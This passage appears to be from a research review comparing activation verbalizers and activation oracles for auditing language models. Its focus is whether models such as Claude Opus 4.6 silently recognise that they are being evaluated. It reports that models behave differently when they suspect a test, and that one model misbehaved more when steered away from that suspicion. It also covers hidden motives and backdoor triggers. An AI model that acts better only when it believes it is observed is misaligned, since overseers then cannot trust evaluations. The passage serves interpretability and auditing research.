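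To measure awareness of being evaluated across many transcripts, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one, leaving out tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a language model judged whether each description showed this awareness. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. On 186 descriptions, the grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers 97% of the time.

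Awareness of being tested was hard to distinguish from a description of the test's subject. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a benchmark for AI models, but a reference to an Indian chemistry exam did not.

Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect it was being tested, then checked whether the measure changed too.

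| What they changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the transcript | 16 evaluations and several kinds of real use | More awareness on many of the evaluations |
| The model's activations | Steering towards and away from awareness, on six evaluations | Awareness rose and fell as expected on all six |
| The realism of the prompt | Original and rewritten prompts, on 11 evaluations | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 rewritten versions |

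In the first comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code, which the researchers treated as an approximate noise level. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude.ai.

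The 5% line is rough because, with 2 cases in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 6% is therefore not clearly above the noise, though one at 26% probably is. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA presumably described that topic, and the grader counted the description as awareness.

That error points to a weakness in two of the three comparisons, because the text itself differs between evaluations and real conversations, and between original and rewritten prompts. One rewrite, for example, turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. An AV that only recovered the text and recognised exam questions would also report less awareness after this change. The researchers could have ruled this out by having a language model read the same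 passages and judge how much they looked like a test.

Steering is a better control because the prompt stays the same. The researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matching prompt that didn't. They added this vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows that the NLA can detect this direction even when the model writes nothing about a test. But because the researchers added the direction themselves, the result doesn't show how often Opus represents it without steering.

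The direction seems to affect behaviour. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 away from awareness of being tested in its automated audits, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse. Without steering, it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real conversations.

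### Why the percentages are only relative

An awareness rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model gave a 20% probability to being tested, or even that it suspected a test in a fifth of the transcripts. The rate depends heavily on how many descriptions the grader reads. If each one has a probability p of being flagged, and they are independent, the probability of flagging a transcript with 50 descriptions is

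1 − (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>

This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and 39% when p is 1%. With only 10 descriptions, the 39% would drop to 10%. Real descriptions from one transcript aren't independent, so the exact numbers will differ. Comparisons still make sense only when the number of tokens is the same.

The results for Mythos Preview depend heavily on the unit of counting. Anthropic removed transcripts from scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, then read a single token at the start of each of the model's turns in the remaining transcripts.

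| Unit | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| One turn | 7.6%, including awareness that the model stated |
| One conversation | 28.7%, unstated awareness only |
| One full investigation, which can contain several conversations | More than half |

Some investigations ended with a discussion of the test itself, which raised the last figure. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary use of Claude Code (about 0.3%) showed signs of test awareness, compared with 7.6% in audits. However, ordinary coding also looks very different from an audit about, say, an AI facing shutdown.

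Anthropic compared these results with those of a linear probe for evaluation awareness. The two agreed only weakly, and the probe was noisy. Both methods flagged four published examples, including one in which a user tried to buy enriched uranium from a fictional online market. Agreement makes those examples more credible, but the weak overall correlation means at least one method often missed awareness or reported it wrongly.

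The NLA measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 openly mentioned being tested. One reason is that the responses ran to several thousand tokens, and only a small part of each mentioned a test. If awareness showed at 40 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all 40 about 60% of the time.

However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even tokens right next to the open statement often had descriptions that didn't mention a test, so reading more tokens would not solve the whole problem. The NLA missed something the model had just written or was about to write, so we can't take a low rate on another test as evidence that the model suspected nothing.

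The earlier system card reported very high rates of unstated test awareness for the same model on a blackmail test, also based on 50 random tokens. It used an earlier reader model and a different grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results can't both be good estimates of how often Opus suspected it was being tested, unless the test changed a lot.

### A model whose suspicions are known

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides the missing ground truth for checking oracles, but not NLAs. Donnelly, Chapple, Puerto and Abdelnabi trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen further to do this without discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

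The symbol seems to be a reasonable label. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it normally appeared in 5% of replies, but in 94% when the system prompt said the conversation was an evaluation. When the prompt said it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. However, the symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, not the suspicious intent behind safety tests. In agentic tasks, it was rare even when the model had been told it was being evaluated.

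The experimenters gave an oracle activations from before the symbol appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The oracle had been trained on the original Qwen, so it couldn't have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for the best question wording, layer and position.

| Test set | Oracle | Qwen without the oracle training |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 |
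| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 |

These results are weak, and they are probably slightly inflated because the experimenters chose the best version using the same four test sets. The BBH score is also doubtful because prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

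Without oracle training, Qwen's AUC of 0.196 is far from chance, and reversing its answers would raise it to 0.804. With the answers reversed, it would do about as well as the oracle or better on the first three sets. The oracle's training may therefore have helped mostly by getting the model to apply the label "evaluation" to evaluations instead of non-evaluations. That is still useful, since an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the answers.

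Other methods weren't reliable either. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and the best score from the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, was 0.717. Some of the difficulty may be that the model could recognise a test after the point where the experimenters read its activations.

This is consistent with the results for Opus 4.6, which compare groups of transcripts. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. That is enough to distinguish the averages of two groups of 100 transcripts, but not to classify a single transcript reliably. Similarly, an NLA could show that a model suspects one benchmark more than another, yet be unreliable for a single conversation.

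### What auditors report, and what they miss

Anthropic has also reported on evaluation awareness in two later models. It found that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised evaluations or reasoned about being graded, and didn't always say so. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Both findings could have come from probes rather than NLAs, so they aren't evidence of how well NLAs work.

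*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection applies strongly to the NLA results for Opus 4.6. The target, the AV and the AR were all versions of Claude, another Claude wrote the summaries for the warm start, and Claude models graded many of the descriptions. The finding about faulty translations is more convincing, partly because the final piece of evidence for it did not come from a Claude model.

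The published cases are also a selected sample. They show that descriptions can give auditors a hypothesis worth testing, and in the Russian case the hypothesis led auditors to a real fault in the training data. But the cases can't establish a success rate, because nobody has published how many strange behaviours auditors examined with an NLA without learning anything, or how many convincing descriptions misled them.

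The auditing game with the planted reward-model motive gives some idea of how much the full record might differ from the published case studies. Without access to the training data, an auditor with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. A report of only the successful attempts would have been accurate and impressive, but it would have left out at least 85% of the audits.

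Missed cases are even harder to count in a production model, because an auditor who finds no hidden motive usually can't tell whether there was one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the phrase that triggers it, even when other tools can detect the trigger in the model's activations.

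## Using both methods: direct comparisons, cost and procedure

### Turning an NLA into an oracle

An activation verbalizer and an activation oracle are both copies of the target model that take in an activation and write text, so researchers can turn one into the other by changing the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They fine-tuned versions of the verbalizer from four points in its training, including the warm start, each on the LatentQA questions.

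They compared these oracles with two alternatives. One was plain Opus 4.6, fine-tuned on the same questions with no earlier practice at reading activations. The other first learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation, a task that takes less compute. Every oracle that started from an AV beat the one that started from plain Opus. But starting from the text-reproduction task often worked just as well as starting from an AV, and the warm-started AV sometimes made a better oracle than versions with more reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any practice at turning activations into text, whether or not the text helps to reconstruct the activations.

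After training on two or three million examples of the task that took fewer resources, the oracles ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead. Despite this drawback, the researchers conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for a strong oracle.

The LatentQA questions may have hidden some of the NLA's advantage. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that those questions encourage guessing, and proposes writing new ones about topics that recur across many NLA descriptions of the same activation. The correct answers would then come from the activation rather than from the target's instructions. However, the oracle could also learn any mistake that the NLA makes consistently.

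### The same activations, read by both

In Denamganaï's test, a language model judged true and edited accounts of a conversation. It gained 26% from the NLA's descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's activations, 19% from the oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens. The 95% interval for the NLA is 18% to 34%, so its lead over the oracle is uncertain.

Anyone with the transcript could have solved that task, so Denamganaï added one that can't be solved from the transcript alone. The target models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If a model switched to D, the hint had caused its answer. In the control cases, the hint named the option the model had chosen without it. The transcripts with hints look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires the run without the hint.

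A judge could still use its knowledge of the correct answers as a shortcut, because the hints that changed an answer were always wrong and the control hints were usually right. Once Denamganaï removed this shortcut, the judge recovered little from any reader's text. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A linear probe trained to detect the hint's effect did find it in the activations.

This comparison is fair to both methods at describing activations, but it doesn't test the oracle's main advantage, which is answering specific questions, because nobody asked it about the hint. When researchers have asked oracles specific questions, as in the tests on edited prompts, neither method did better than reading the transcript.

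### How much a description or an answer should count

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted text more weight than an answer because a question supplies a cue to guess from. A likelihood ratio makes the argument precise:

LR = P(output | property present) / P(output | property absent)

Multiplying the odds before reading the output by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an activation represents the user as Russian, or odds of 1 to 19. The probabilities in the two middle columns are invented for illustration.

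| Output | If the activation represents a Russian user | If it doesn't | LR | Auditor's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description mentions Russian | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 | 68% |
| Description doesn't mention it | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 3% |
| Oracle answers "yes" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 14% |
| Oracle answers "no" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.7% |

Here the oracle detects the property more than twice as often as the NLA does, but its "yes" is much weaker evidence because it also often answers "yes" when the property is absent. Its "no" is more informative, cutting the auditor's probability that the property is present to about a seventh, while an NLA description that doesn't mention the property barely changes that probability.

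The ratio for a description depends heavily on how often the AV mentions the topic when the activation doesn't contain it. In the Russian case, the descriptions hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, which is some evidence that this was rare. With the secret-word models, "book" and "song" turned up for nearly every version, so either word would have a ratio close to 1. An AV can also produce a guess from a cue in the activation, such as that the user is Russian from the word "vodka", without a question about it.

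Answers are easier to score than descriptions. An auditor can ask one question about a thousand activations and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with those for control transcripts, which measures the ratio instead of assuming it. To do the same with descriptions, the auditor needs a judge to decide whether each one mentions the topic, and judges sometimes miss a mention.

The wording of the question can spoil this advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, on a test about why a model gave a deliberately poor answer, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which names a cause for the oracle to confirm.

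Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tests and reported results for whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't already know the answers can't choose a wording this way, so real audits may go somewhat worse than the published scores suggest. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that AUC varies much less with the wording than accuracy does, so using AUC helps.

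### What training and running them costs

| Reader model | Target model | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours |
| Oracle | Gemma 2 9B | 12 H100-hours |
| Oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours |
| NLA | Gemma 3 27B | 1.5 days on two nodes of eight H100s, or 576 H100-hours |

The oracle figures come from Karvonen and colleagues, and the NLA figure comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The NLA for Gemma 3 27B took about six times as many GPU-hours as the oracle for Llama, a model more than twice as large, and the NLA figure excludes the warm start. The hardware and settings differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

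Most of the gap comes from how the two methods are trained. An oracle is trained on existing answers, and only a small set of added weights is adjusted. An NLA requires training two models, one of which has to generate new text throughout training. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B, the AV generated 500 × 256 × 8 descriptions, or about a million, of up to 150 tokens each. The oracle for the same model also had about a million training examples, but it didn't have to generate any of them.

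An auditor may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their Claude NLAs seem to work on related versions, though they didn't study this carefully. But reconstruction got much worse for some of the fine-tuned models described earlier.

Their NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output, and they regard that transcript length as roughly the practical limit. Transcripts in production audits are often longer, so auditors have to choose sections or sample tokens. Describing 50 random tokens takes only about 25,000 tokens, but can easily miss a brief thought.

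The compute an oracle uses depends on how many questions the auditor asks. If each answer takes 20 tokens, the answers to 25 questions about an activation are as long as one NLA description. The oracle can also read a run of activations at once. For an auditor with two or three specific questions, it takes less compute than writing descriptions. However, the auditor can store descriptions and search them later for a topic that nobody had thought of at the time.

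### One investigation, step by step

The steps below come from several papers, none of which tests the whole sequence. Suppose an AI agent in a simulated office finds a confidential file and decides not to leak it. Its written reasoning never mentions a test, and an auditor wants to know whether it suspected it was being tested.

The auditor starts with the NLA, to avoid suggesting an answer. Following the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditor describes a sample of the agent's tokens, looks for themes and gives more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. If a few descriptions mention an artificial scenario, the auditor should also describe the same number of tokens from ordinary office work, to find out how often such phrases appear there.

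Next come questions to an oracle, in opposed wordings. The experimenters behind *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* put "evaluation" and "deployment" to the oracle in both orders. Each time, they subtracted the oracle's raw score for "deployment" from its score for "evaluation", and they averaged the two differences. If s is the oracle's preference for "evaluation" and b is its preference for whichever option comes last, the two differences are

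s − b and s + b

and their average is s. For example, differences of −0.4 and 2.0 give s = 0.8 and b = 1.2. An auditor who asked only the first version would have concluded that the agent thought it was in deployment.

Swapping the options doesn't remove a general preference for the word "evaluation". The auditor therefore asks both versions again without any activations, as Jakkli and colleagues recommend. If the average is still 0.8, the activations made no difference.

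A useful variation keeps the question but supplies an activation from another conversation, as Denamganaï did to find each monitor's floor. This may be a fairer control than leaving the activation out, because an oracle seldom or never trains on prompts without one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a similar "swap test" of whether the answer changes when the activations come from a clearly different context. A text-only control is still necessary to rule out text inversion.

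If the answers pass these checks and agree with the NLA, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated methods, because both readers began as copies of the same model and may share its tendencies. Neither result shows that the suspicion affected the agent's decision.

To test that, the auditor changes the prompt and reruns the agent many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite test prompts to be more realistic, and a separate Claude grader often judged that the new versions were more realistic. They rewrote only the user's messages, because the system prompts contained tool descriptions that the tasks needed. If the agent leaks the file more often in the realistic version, its good behaviour may have depended on the scenario looking artificial.

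Rewriting the text changes many things at once, so the auditor can also leave the text unchanged and steer the agent away from test awareness by adding a vector to its activations. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the model generally stayed coherent when the vector was added at every layer and was about a tenth as long as a typical middle-layer activation. The auditor again needs to run a control with an unrelated vector of the same length.

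Even a clear result would not settle Šekrst and Geld's question of whether the agent believed it was being tested or only registered that the prompt was artificial. But if the agent behaves worse whenever a scenario looks real, the auditor has found something important either way.

### When a simpler tool is enough

A linear probe is usually the better choice when the auditor knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it, since even the narrowly trained oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles* never clearly beat one. Probes also take far less compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token of a production model's reinforcement learning, but think that running probes or SAEs might be feasible.

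A probe can also find information that a reader model fails to put into words, as in Denamganaï's test with hints. But a probe may learn something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect in the labelled examples. On evaluation awareness, the best probe was about as unreliable as the oracle.

The auditor often doesn't need activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect a model's hallucinations from a single activation, but simple prompting also did well in an informal experiment. They acknowledge the extra complexity may not be worth it for some common tasks. A model's written reasoning is often enough, and a stronger model may be able to infer from the transcript what a weaker one can't report about it.

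Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking the target model whether the conversation was a test might also work, although the model might lie or notice new clues. If the auditor already suspects a particular part of the prompt, the quickest check is to change that part and see what the model does.

That leaves reader models for cases where the auditor has no hypothesis, has no labelled examples, or has good reason to distrust what the audited model writes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends oracles for complicated, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning. According to the paper, they will probably be especially valuable for models that do much of their reasoning in activations instead of text, because that reasoning would leave no text to read.
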